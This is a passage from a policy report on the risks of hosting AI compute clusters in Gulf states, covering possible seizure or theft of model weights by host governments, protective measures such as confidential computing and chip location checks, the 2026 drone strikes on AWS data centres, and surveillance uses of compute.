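The Remote Access Security Act is not one of the three bills Eastland lists. Unless Congress passes it, either with those bills or separately, the dispute over whether BIS has the authority to regulate rented chips will remain open.

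## Could a host government seize a cluster or steal the models on it?

BIS aimed its chip rules mainly at China, and they do little to guard against a cluster's host government. That government controls the police, courts and power grid, and it could take over a data centre within hours. Stealing a usable copy of a private model is harder, and how much harder depends mostly on the developer's precautions. The question matters most in the Gulf, where American companies run their own models or plan to. China's big clusters belong to Chinese companies, and a 2017 law already requires them to help the country's intelligence services.

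### Taking the site

In May 2025, Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security told the national security news site The Cipher Brief that the UAE and Saudi Arabia can "override legislation overnight" if they see a national interest in doing so. Russia moved that fast in July 2023, when it took control of the local businesses of Danone and Carlsberg by presidential decree. The Gulf's own record is milder. Saudi Arabia took over the oil company Aramco by buying out its American shareholders in stages between 1973 and 1980.

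A state that seized a cluster would get working chips. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no remote off switch, and the software already on the servers would keep running. The cluster would decay slowly. Meta reported in 2024 that faulty chips or chip memory had interrupted a 54-day training run on 16,384 H100s about 200 times. Even if every such fault destroyed a chip, a cluster without spare parts would lose about 8 per cent of its chips a year and still have more than three-quarters of them after three years. In a rough parallel, Russian airlines kept hundreds of leased Western aircraft in 2022 and went on flying most of them without official parts or software updates.

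A state that seized a cluster would not get the next generation of chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that chips and servers last three to six years, and note that a model on a local site falls behind without updates from its provider. Foreign engineers would probably leave, although G42 and its data-centre company, Khazna, have experienced staff of their own. The state would therefore gain a few years of useful computing but lose all future supply. That would be a bad choice for a country that plans to be in the AI business for decades, but a ruler who thinks the next few years will decide everything might consider it reasonable.

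If the developer had set up the site to allow it, it could respond within minutes by cutting the site off from its network and withholding the keys that decrypt its models. The US government could freeze the state's assets in the United States the same day and stop further chip shipments within days. These measures would not recover the hardware. Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief that once the chips are abroad, "you really are not getting them back anytime soon".

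If G42 owns the chips at Stargate UAE, the Emirati government would only have to send OpenAI's and Oracle's operators home to take control of the cluster, which might not look like a seizure. Adamson said in 2025 that American cloud companies would operate about 80 per cent of the computing capacity going to the UAE. That arrangement protects against a careless or dishonest local operator, but not against the police.

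### Ordering the operator to hand over data or access

Instead of raiding the site, the government could secretly order the company that runs it to hand over a customer's data or open an unmonitored account on the model, and forbid the company to tell anyone. The employees who receive the order live in the country and could go to prison for refusing. If they complied, the government could read what users had typed. It might also use the model without the developer's checks for misuse, because some of those checks are separate software that anyone in full control of the servers can switch off.

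The host government would still not have the weights and would depend on the developer for newer versions. But the arrangement could last for years, because the developer's head office and the US government might never learn of it.

What an operator can hand over depends on who holds the encryption keys. When Apple moved its Chinese customers' iCloud accounts to a state-owned company's data centre in 2018, it stored the keys in China too, so the Chinese authorities no longer had to go through an American court.

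CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* describes the opposite worry in Abu Dhabi, that US investigators can use the American CLOUD Act to demand data that American companies hold abroad. G42's cloud subsidiary, Core42, has therefore added its own encryption to Microsoft's Azure cloud, so that a foreign government could obtain the data but not read it. If Core42 holds the keys, the Emirati government can order it to decrypt the data, while Microsoft and the US government can see only the encrypted version.

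### Placing or pressing insiders

According to US prosecutors, Saudi officials recruited two Twitter employees in California as insiders in the mid-2010s, and one of them looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts. A Gulf government has much more power over people who work on its own territory, because it can detain its citizens and it issues foreign technicians' residence permits.

Adamson, who has visited one of the UAE's data centres, told The Cipher Brief that many of them bar Chinese nationals. The ban may help against Beijing, but no company could run a site in Abu Dhabi while excluding everyone the Emirati government can pressure.

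An insider with the right access could give the state a model's weights, which a raid or a legal order might fail to obtain. The state would not get later versions, but it could run the stolen model immediately if it had its own cluster. The developer might take months to notice the theft, and sanctions could then punish the state but not recover the weights. In late 2024 Yusuf Mahmood of RAND, an American research organisation, told Transformer, a publication on AI policy, that companies should expect weights to be "significantly harder" to secure abroad. Konstantin Pilz, a semiconductor researcher, said in the same article that one reason is that US intelligence agencies are less able to prevent or investigate thefts there.

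### Threatening power or permits

The UAE has already used this kind of pressure on a foreign technology company. In August 2010, its telecoms regulator announced that it would suspend BlackBerry's services that October because the Canadian company sent users' encrypted data abroad, out of reach of Emirati law. Three days before the deadline, the regulator said the services now complied, but neither side published the terms.

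A government can threaten to disrupt a data centre on its territory. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to prioritise AI projects, which helps explain why building there is fast. The same officials could also delay a power connection. The researchers compare large host states with members of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, and argue that even a single-digit share of the world's computing supply could give its hosts influence if they could credibly threaten to take it offline.

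The comparison only partly fits the Gulf. An oil exporter can leave its oil in the ground and sell it later, but computing time that goes unused is lost. The same researchers estimate that a 100-megawatt site full of Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month, so a gigawatt at Stargate UAE would earn about $2 billion a month. If G42 owns the chips, much of the loss from a shutdown would fall on a company whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. Shutting down a site that Amazon owns would have a lower direct cost for the state, but every other foreign tenant would notice. Small threats, such as delaying a permit for the next building, are probably more useful to the host because they can stay private.

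A developer can move users' requests to another region within hours if it has spare capacity there. A large training run is harder to move because few sites that large are idle. The US government can respond with its own threats, and the UAE has a reason to take them seriously at least until BIS decides whether to extend G42's approval beyond 6 April 2027.

### Why training and inference carry different risks

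Besides the current weights, the servers at a training site hold the training code and much of the data, which a rival could use to build further models. The model being trained is often one that nobody outside the company has seen. The developer has to trust the host until the training run is over. If it regularly saves copies of the model elsewhere, it can limit the damage from a sudden cut-off to a few days' work plus the search for another cluster. A seized training cluster would also be more useful to the state than one built only to run models, because it has the fast links needed to train large models.

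An inference site usually holds users' data and models that are already on sale, so a developer that lost the site would lose revenue but little research. However, many copies of the weights are exposed for as long as the site operates. The chips must read a large part of the model to produce each word of an answer, and they can do this quickly enough only if the weights are in their own memory. If 72 chips, the number in one of Nvidia's GB300 racks, shared each copy, the 35,000 chips that the US government approved for G42 in 2025 would hold nearly 500 copies.

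A developer can avoid exposing its models to the host government by serving local users from a data centre in another country. Responses take slightly longer to arrive, and some customers can't legally use a foreign data centre. Emirati law, for instance, requires health data to stay in the country unless the government authorises an exception. Alternatively, the developer could serve only older models locally. A G42 executive told CSIS that the United States might keep each new generation of chips to itself for about six months before exporting it. If developers waited as long before deploying each new model locally, a thief would get only an older version.

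Restricting the network links between groups of chips would also reduce what a Gulf state could do with a cluster after seizing it, at least until it obtained new network equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes this design for treaty verification, with fast links within groups of, say, 128 chips and very slow links to the outside. Such a cluster can still serve text to users, but its groups cannot efficiently train a large model together.

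### RAND's security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Sella Nevo et al., 2024) sets out five security levels (SLs) that are commonly used to judge how well weights are protected. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker it should usually stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
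| SL3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state service, ordinary operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top state service, highest priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues judged that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would take years and government help. They recommended keeping weights on a few closely controlled systems and limiting how many employees can access them. A company that serves its best model from hundreds of racks in several countries is spreading the weights across many systems, contrary to that advice.

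A host government has advantages on its own territory that a foreign spy service would have to work to get, such as physical access to the site, control of the telephone and internet networks, and legal cover for its agents. The UAE's cyber forces are weaker than those of China or the United States, but it would need much less capability to attack a cluster at home. A developer that wants protection from the host should probably aim for at least SL4, and for SL5 if it trains frontier models there.

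### The CSIS visit to a G42 site

Outsiders have published very little about security inside the Gulf's AI data centres. The best account is in the CSIS paper, whose four researchers visited the UAE in late 2024 and toured a 21-megawatt site that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft. G42 told them that it had voluntarily adopted more than 100 controls from a catalogue by NIST, the US standards institute, and that it followed the conditions in its American export licences and made extra checks on customers who train frontier models. One G42 representative valued the Chinese hardware the company had scrapped at $1.7 billion to $2 billion, though another admitted that a sizeable part had already lost much of its value.

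The researchers found the controls consistent with ordinary commercial practice in the United States, but they could not fully verify G42's broader claims. A visitor can see that a control exists, but its strength usually depends on technical details that a tour does not reveal. The UAE government paid travel costs for some members of the delegation, but not for the RAND participants, and had no say in the text.

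The researchers mainly doubted the commercial standard itself. Data centres normally guard against criminals and privacy breaches, and CSIS cites RAND's conclusion that model weights need much stronger protection than AI companies or cloud providers in either country were achieving. The researchers had China in mind as the attacker.

The visit is even weaker evidence about the Emirati government, because the government could give orders to the people who run the controls. The same paper cites press reports that G42 absorbed large parts of DarkMatter, a state-controlled company that took part in hacking and surveillance of journalists and activists. It also cites a Semafor report that Pentagon contractors test the Microsoft-operated sites for weaknesses that China could exploit. These tests would be better evidence than a tour, but the results do not appear to be public.

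G42 may also face commercial pressure to relax its controls. One of its executives complained to the researchers that compliance had made its costs "too high" and was driving customers to less strict competitors. Since July 2026, BIS has been unable to use licences for new chips to hold G42 to those controls.

### Encryption and confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects weights stored on a disk or crossing a network, so a thief who takes the disk can't use them without the key. But the server has to decrypt the weights before the chips can calculate with them, and from then on an administrator with full control of the machine could normally copy them.

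Confidential computing, which Nvidia has offered since the H100, gives the chip a protected area that even the server's administrator cannot read. It is used with attestation, a way for a chip to prove what software it is running. When the server starts, the chip computes a digital fingerprint of its software and signs it with a private key from the factory. The developer's computer, which can be in the United States, checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the version the developer has approved. If the signature is valid and the fingerprints match, it sends the key for the weights, and the chip decrypts them inside the protected area. A chip running altered software would produce a different fingerprint and would not receive the key.

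This also helps in a seizure. The chips' memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so a state that cut the power or restarted the servers would need the developer to send the key again. To capture the weights, it would have to keep the servers running while it broke into them.

A state that holds the hardware has time to try to break its security. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access could extract signing keys from servers with current Intel and AMD processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. With those keys, an attacker could also undermine attestation for Nvidia's confidential computing. Intel and AMD do not claim to protect against such physical attacks. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart had already doubted that existing chips were secure enough against well-resourced states. Guards and cameras matter as much as cryptography against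 such an attacker, but the host government can overrule the guards.

### Location checks and off switches

Location checks, which the Chip Security Act would require in some form, deal with a different problem, the smuggling of chips to another place. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Abu Dhabi within two milliseconds must be less than 200 kilometres away. If the chip were in Beijing, some 6,000 kilometres away, the exchange would take at least 60 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. Scher and Thiergart explain that the weak point is the chip's private key, because anyone who extracted it could have another device answer in the chip's place.

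Such checks help against diversion to another country but not against seizure, because a government that takes over chips in Abu Dhabi does not have to move them.

Seizure would be less attractive if chips stopped working without regular permission from abroad. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a design with 10,000 small security blocks on each chip. Each block disables part of the chip if its usage allowance runs out without being renewed. The blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. But Ansari found no working prototype in the research on chips that measure or limit their own use. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus another four years until enough chips have the feature. The chips for Stargate UAE's first gigawatt, which Epoch AI expects by January 2028, will almost certainly arrive without it. Governments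 also have a reason not to buy chips that Washington can turn off.

Ansari argues that hardware for monitoring AI does not have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, the standard nuclear inspectors use. This is sensible for counting chips or checking their use, because an exporting government that discovers a breach can stop the next shipment. It is not enough to protect model weights, because someone may have copied them by the time the developer finds a broken seal.

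Scher and Thiergart also discuss an enclosure that destroys the chip when it detects tampering, which would be better for protecting model weights. In 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version of the wider system in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

### Legal promises and data embassies

Under a developer's contract with a host, disputes often go to international arbitrators. They can award money, usually after several years, but they cannot force a government to return a building or delete a stolen model. The United States has no bilateral investment treaty with the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Qatar, so an American company has to rely on its contract or invest through a country that has a treaty with the host state.

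A data embassy depends on a promise between two states. Estonia set up the first in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement. It keeps copies of important government records in a data centre there, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter Estonia's part of the site without Estonia's consent, much as with an ordinary embassy. Commercial versions apply foreign law to the data but do not bar the host's officials from the building. Bahrain passed such a law for foreign cloud customers in 2018. Microsoft and G42 have announced a "trusted data zone" in Kenya where, according to CSIS, data from other countries could remain under those countries' laws.

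Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for comment in April 2025. The draft would let a foreign government have a "private hub" for its own use, with immunities like those of an embassy. In an "extended hub", a company would run the site under the foreign country's law, by agreement with both governments. A "virtual hub" would be a Saudi provider's data centre where foreign customers' data came under the law of a country that the Saudi authorities had approved. That country's courts could issue orders about the data. An American developer could plausibly use an extended or virtual hub.

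Such a law would stop routine demands from the local police and courts, but it would do little in a crisis, because the king can change a law by royal decree and no Saudi court could prevent him. The agreement with another government gives stronger protection, because that government can retaliate in more ways than a company can. A virtual hub would rely mainly on Saudi law, so it would have less of that protection.

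### Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's warnings

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case against Gulf clusters in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He expected AI systems to overtake human experts within a few years, and he argued that the clusters companies were then planning might train and run those systems. He warned that a Gulf government could steal the weights and perhaps pass them to China, or seize the cluster when international competition became tense. Even if it did neither, the possibility would, in his view, give a dictatorship influence over the most powerful technology in the world. Aschenbrenner wanted the clusters in the United States or close democratic allies, and thought American natural gas could power them if the US government relaxed its rules.

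Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, starts from a similar premise in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He imagines a cluster with the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners (reported in Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *'Country of geniuses in a data center'*) and asks what would happen if "an existing powerful actor, such as a dictator or rogue corporate actor" controlled it (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On The Adolescence of Technology*).

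Amodei worries most about China, and much less about non-democratic states that only host large data centres. He writes that their governments could expropriate the data centres and use the AI for their own ends, but could not advance the frontier themselves. He also sees a case for building in such countries if companies from democracies control the data centres, because this could help democracies compete with China. He is cautious about very large sites in countries where the rule of law is weak. He doesn't specify a size, but Stargate UAE would surely count at its full gigawatt. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him calling AI companies the "next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments, so he does not think American ownership fully removes the risk.

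Spies can steal weights in the United States as well. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China, and Nevo and colleagues did not think American developers could stop a top state operation. But a thief needs only one copy, so every additional site adds to the risk. If, for example, a developer faced a 10 per cent chance of theft each year at home and an independent 5 per cent chance at a new site abroad, the combined risk would be 14.5 per cent. Weak security at home is a reason to improve it, but does not make the foreign site safe. The host government could also seize the cluster or use the threat of seizure to put pressure on the developer. The US government can put pressure on companies too, but they can challenge it in independent courts.

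Dependence on American supply is a better reason to doubt that a Gulf government would seize a cluster or steal a model, at least today. Most of the chips for the planned sites have yet to arrive, G42's approval will soon need BIS's attention, and Emirati funds hold large investments in the United States that the president could freeze. A government that stole a model now would gain a product that soon goes out of date and risk a business it has spent years building. Aschenbrenner's scenario is unlikely in an ordinary year.

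The threat of losing access to new chips would deter a host government much less under the conditions that thezvi and Amodei describe. If a model could give its owner a decisive advantage within months, the loss would come too late to matter. thezvi argues that anyone who controls an AI capable of taking over can take over too. Amodei wrote that such AI could be one or two years away, while thezvi puts the chance of its arriving by the end of 2027 below 10 per cent. Even if thezvi is right, his estimate stops before Stargate UAE is due to be complete. Phillips-Robins and colleagues model a data centre over twelve years, and a developer that builds one has to trust the host for about that long.

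American influence also depends on keeping a lead in AI technology. Emirati officials told the CSIS researchers that they were willing to break with Chinese AI suppliers mainly because they believed American technology was better. If that changed, the researchers warn, the UAE could turn back to Chinese companies, as it did for its 5G networks.

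## What has war done to data centres in the Gulf?

So far, a foreign attacker has done far more damage to the Gulf's data centres than their host governments have. The United States and Israel began an offensive against Iran on 28 February 2026. Within three days, Iranian drones had damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. Reuters knew of no earlier case in which military action had disrupted a major American technology company's data centre, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

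### The strikes of March and April

AWS divides its network into regions, and each region into at least three availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres, far enough from the other zones that a fire or power cut in one should not affect the others. The UAE and Bahrain each have one region with three zones.

On the afternoon of 1 March, what AWS (2026) first called "objects" struck a data centre in one of its Emirati zones and started a fire. Firefighters shut off the power, including the generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to turn it back on. It expected to recover within hours. The next morning, within three minutes, it reported trouble in a second Emirati zone and one in Bahrain. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that AWS admitted for the first time that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the UAE. In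 Bahrain, a drone came down near a building and did enough damage to disable it. Water from the firefighting caused further damage.

With two of the Emirati region's three zones down, customers could not start new virtual servers anywhere in the region, and its storage and database services were failing. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* lists banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery among the services that the attacks disrupted. It adds that the US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's model Claude on AWS but has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its work.

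Arab News' *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026) reports that drone activity disrupted AWS's Bahrain region again on 23 March, which Amazon confirmed the next day. In April a second Bahraini zone failed and the whole region became unavailable. By 30 April, AWS expected repairs in Bahrain and the UAE to take several months. Some customers' systems in the UAE were still running normally, so Just Security overstates the outage when it describes the company's servers in both countries as offline since early March.

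### The data Amazon could not recover

On 15 September, AWS said it could not restore "the resources and data hosted exclusively" in the first Emirati zone it had lost. It was still trying to recover data in the other two zones and in services that span the region. The loss in Bahrain was wider, covering everything that customers had kept only in that region.

AWS has not published how many customers lost data, or how much. Most of its Bahraini customers moved out between the first damage in March and the failure of the second zone in April, so a few weeks' warning probably saved more data than any later repair could have. Customers in the first Emirati zone had no warning, and from the first afternoon they could not reach any data they had not copied elsewhere.

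On 13 November, more than eight months after the first strike, AWS still marked both regions as disrupted. The affected services included Bedrock, through which AWS sells access to AI models. AWS has promised news about the UAE "in the coming months". It has also promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027, according to The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network* (2026).

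### Why copies within one region were not enough

Availability zones protect against accidents that affect one place at a time. AWS keeps a region's zones within 100 kilometres of each other, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). At that distance, a signal's round trip takes about a millisecond, so a database can write each change to several zones before confirming it, and users will not notice the delay.

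S3, the company's main storage service, works across zones and can survive the loss of any one of them. It ran normally on 1 March after the first Emirati zone lost power, but its error rates rose when the second failed. By 3 March customers could store and retrieve new files, but full access to older ones depended on repairing the damaged sites. Each virtual server and its disks are in a single zone, so customers have to arrange copies in other zones themselves.

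The design works well if failures are independent. If each of three zones independently has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least two fail in the same year is about 0.03 per cent. But if the most likely cause is a war in which an attacker targets the company's buildings, one zone's failure makes another much more likely, and the chance of losing two approaches 1 per cent.

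To survive such a war, a copy of the data has to be in another cloud region, which for AWS customers in the UAE or Bahrain means another country. AWS recommended regions in the United States, Europe or Asia, depending on customers' own rules about where they may store data.

A frontier developer can keep copies of its model weights elsewhere, but it could still lose a lot of computing power. Builders usually put a training cluster on one campus, with no second zone to take over if it fails. The first gigawatt at Stargate UAE is to cost $30 billion, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate revenue of nearly $200 million a month for a 100-megawatt site. At that rate, an eight-month outage of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts would mean about $3 billion in lost revenue.

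### The threat to Stargate UAE and the July strikes

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. The caption read "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and which Iran has attacked during the war. In September, G42 told Reuters work on the campus was going to plan, which suggests the site had escaped serious damage.

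The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, also threatened Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft and Google that month, according to *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026).

The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June to end the war, but in July President Trump declared the ceasefire over and both sides resumed their strikes. On 21 July the IRGC claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with several cruise missiles. *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the IRGC described the attack as retaliation for American strikes on the construction site of an Iranian nuclear power plant. On 24 July the IRGC claimed to have destroyed Amazon's remaining building in Bahrain,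 according to *В Иране заявили, что уничтожили здание дата-центра Amazon в Бахрейне* (2026), published by RIA Novosti, another Russian state outlet.

The evidence for the July hits is thin, though Just Security treats them as fact. Altawell (2026) notes in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* that nobody had independently verified the first claim. AWS's September notice on Bahrain mentions damage in March and April but none in July. The region had been unavailable since April, so new strikes would have interrupted little or no service, though they could have ended any remaining hope of recovering data.

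### What the war adds to the cost of building

Before the war, the UAE's main advantage was speed. Connecting a 100-megawatt site took about 22 months there, compared with two years in the United States. Just Security adds three effects of the war to the cost model behind those figures: a six-month delay, a 10 per cent rise in construction costs other than IT equipment, and war insurance at 0.5 per cent of capital spending a year. It finds that these would probably push the return on a data centre in the UAE below that of one in the United States.

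The delay alone turns a lead of two months into a lag of four. Phillips-Robins and colleagues' figures for delay and lifetime, combined with Epoch AI's construction costs, give a rough idea of what each assumption is worth:

| Assumption | Approximate cost for a 100-megawatt site |
|---|---|
| Six-month delay | $275 million |
| Non-IT construction costs 10 per cent higher | $120 million |
| War insurance at 0.5 per cent a year | $230 million over twelve years |

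The total is about $625 million, or 6 per cent of the roughly $10 billion that such a site in the United States is worth over its lifetime. The insurance figure does not account for interest, which would lower it. Cheap Gulf energy is unlikely to offset this, because even free electricity would save an American site less than the $550 million it loses from a year's delay. Lower taxes or help from the Emirati government could still make up the difference.

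The insurance assumption is the most doubtful. A premium of 0.5 per cent a year would cover only the equivalent of one total loss every 200 years, with nothing left for the insurer's own costs. After what happened to Amazon, insurers may well want more. At 2 per cent, the premiums would come to about $900 million over twelve years, more than all three costs in the table together. With a lasting peace, new projects would no longer face the delay or the higher shipping costs, premiums would fall, and the UAE could regain its lead.

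Just Security also expects the war to make it harder to recruit and keep skilled staff. Foreign specialists can leave more easily if the country is attacked, and Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15 per cent of the UAE's AI specialists studied there, compared with nearly 70 per cent in the United States and over 90 per cent in Israel.

### Regional exposure and repression

The attacks are evidence of the danger of building in the region, but almost no evidence of the danger of building in a repressive state. Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that Iran fired at Israel, which Freedom House rates free, as well as at Gulf states with American bases. China's data centres were never in danger from this war, although China is at least as repressive as the UAE. A developer that moved its cluster from Abu Dhabi to Tel Aviv would be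 in a freer country but still within range of Iranian missiles.

A data centre's risk of attack may depend more on its owner's nationality than on the host country's form of government. The IRGC justified a strike on an Amazon site in Bahrain by claiming that it "played a key role in providing intelligence to the US military", according to EnterpriseAM. The IRGC offered no public proof, but an American cloud company that works for the US armed forces could face the same accusation in any country that Iran can reach.

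In peacetime, Germany and Japan each host more American troops than any Gulf state does. This weakens the argument that autocratic rulers put their countries at risk by hosting foreign bases without asking voters. Developers should count war risk as a drawback of the location, separate from the risk that the host government will seize or misuse the cluster.

### What builders and investors have done since

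Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising its plans for its largest project, the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Four of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead. NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* lists protections under discussion, including interceptors for drones and missiles, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and extra power and cooling systems. Sites for military and other highly sensitive data might go underground or inside the mountains of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. Reuters could not establish how close the plan was to being final or what it would cost.

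The first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, is likely to stay near the air base with added protection, according to an executive cited in Sada El-Balad's *الإمارات تُعدّل خطة بناء مركز بيانات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد الهجمات الإيرانية*. Spreading out the rest would limit what one strike could destroy, but every site would still be within Iran's range. A dispersed layout would also suit inference better than training. Putting military data on the same network could give Iran another reason to attack it.

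Building also continues elsewhere in the region. EnterpriseAM, citing the property firm JLL, puts the Middle East's data-centre capacity at about 1 gigawatt, with 2.2 gigawatts under construction and another 12 planned. These figures are weak evidence that developers remain confident, since they may have started or announced many of the projects before the war. Security consultants estimate that fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers, which don't stop drones, cost $5 million to $20 million, and that advanced security can take up to 5 per cent of construction costs.

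Amazon remains in the Gulf, where it is replacing damaged equipment in the UAE and, according to The National, plans to open three sites in Saudi Arabia. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the company has committed $220 billion to infrastructure in 2026, so its losses are small by comparison. Meanwhile, the US government has made it easier to send chips to this dangerous area through BIS's July rule, which was partly a reward for Emirati support in the war.

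Some Gulf money is going abroad. MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund, has increased its commitment to a data centre near Paris with the French AI company Mistral, and Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund is investing heavily in data infrastructure overseas. Just Security links such investments to better returns abroad and, in the French case, to a wish for alternatives to the American and Chinese systems, so the war is at most part of the reason.

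Governments that run their own systems have a harder problem than Amazon, which can move customers to its data centres on other continents. Jesse Marks, who heads the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, told EnterpriseAM that the UAE has been prominent in discussions of "digital embassies". Like Estonia's data embassy, these would store a state's records abroad, but they would also run its systems. No Gulf state has one yet. Marks thinks the main obstacle is finding a host country that will accept sensitive work on its territory without being able to see it.

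## Does hosting compute help a government repress people?

Seizure, theft and missile strikes mainly threaten the companies that own clusters and models. People who live in the host state face another danger, because their own government could use the computing power to watch, censor or imprison them. The governments of China and the Gulf have used computers for all of this for years, but no published evidence ties a frontier-scale cluster to a particular abuse. Stargate UAE had no working capacity in late November 2026, and the users of China's largest sites are mostly not public. The documented cases involve smaller and older systems, and some needed very little computing.

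### Hacked phones and intercepted calls

Project Raven, the best-known Emirati surveillance programme, broke into phones one at a time. Reuters reported in January 2019 that former American intelligence staff had worked for the hacking unit in Abu Dhabi. In 2016 the unit moved to DarkMatter, a company that G42 later partly absorbed, according to press reports. Its targets included Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights activist whom a court sentenced to ten years in prison in 2018 over his social media posts. DarkMatter's founder told the Associated Press in 2018 that the company did no hacking. In 2021 three former members of the unit agreed to pay about $1.7 million to resolve American criminal charges.

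G42 itself was linked to ToTok, a free messaging app. The New York Times, citing American officials, reported in December 2019 that Emirati intelligence used the app to track its users' conversations, contacts and movements. The Associated Press found that Abu Dhabi's company register listed G42 as the sole shareholder of the company behind the app. One of ToTok's creators denied that it was a spying tool and said he knew of no links to Emirati intelligence. Neither operation needed AI chips, since spyware copies data from selected phones and ToTok's users had installed the app themselves.

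Collecting a whole population's calls takes a lot of storage. The best public figures concern Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit. Freedom House rates Israel free, so this report uses the case for its technical details and Microsoft's response. According to Lawfare's summary of an investigation by the Guardian and the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, the unit had stored intercepted Palestinian calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2022 because its own servers could not hold them. The system was meant to handle millions of calls a day. By July 2025, rented Azure servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, though The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) notes that some of it may have belonged to other units.

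Storage seems to have been the main difficulty. Transcribing that many calls and searching them with a language model would take surprisingly few modern chips. The table gives rough estimates for an imaginary country that uses Nvidia's H100. The speeds are assumptions, not measurements:

| Task | Assumed speed of one chip | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribe 3 million three-minute calls a day | 100 hours of speech per hour | About 63 |
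| Read all the transcripts with a language model | 2,000 words a second | About 8 |
| Describe what 300,000 cameras see, continuously | 50 cameras | 6,000 |

Processing the phone calls would take about 71 chips, less than a tenth of what a Chinese company can rent at one foreign site before BIS requires a licence. Even five times that number would be below the threshold. Processing the camera footage would take roughly 5 per cent of the computing power that the US government approved for G42 in 2025. Video is also expensive to send abroad in such quantities, so a government has more reason to want a large cluster nearby for video than for phone calls.

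### Cameras and predictive policing

Matching faces against a list of suspects takes far fewer chips than describing what everyone is doing, and police forces were doing it before the current generation of AI. Dubai's police connected thousands of cameras to face recognition in a programme called Oyoon, which they credited with 319 arrests in 2018. They did not say whether any of those arrests were political.

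Leaked Chinese government documents link software to mass detention in Xinjiang. Police there enter records from checkpoints, phones and electricity meters into the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which flags people for investigation. According to the documents, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and placed another 706 in criminal detention. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police officers' phone app and found that much of it followed simple rules, such as picking out people who used an unusual amount of electricity.

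The closest example of a cluster known to have aided repression is also in Xinjiang. In 2020 The New York Times reported that a computing centre in Urumqi, the regional capital, used Intel and Nvidia chips to process police surveillance footage. Both companies said they had been unaware of any misuse. The centre's computer was one of the 500 fastest in the world, but about 20 H100s could match the slowest machine on the June 2019 list of the top 500. Export controls meant to slow frontier model training would not stop a police force from building something similar today.

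More computing could still make these systems more repressive. Xinjiang's police needed large numbers of officers to visit homes and follow up on flags, and a language model that reads every message and writes every report could replace some of that labour. Governments are likely to try this. But a secret police force would probably gain less from going from a few hundred chips to a gigawatt cluster than from going from no language model to an adequate one.

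### Police access to users' data

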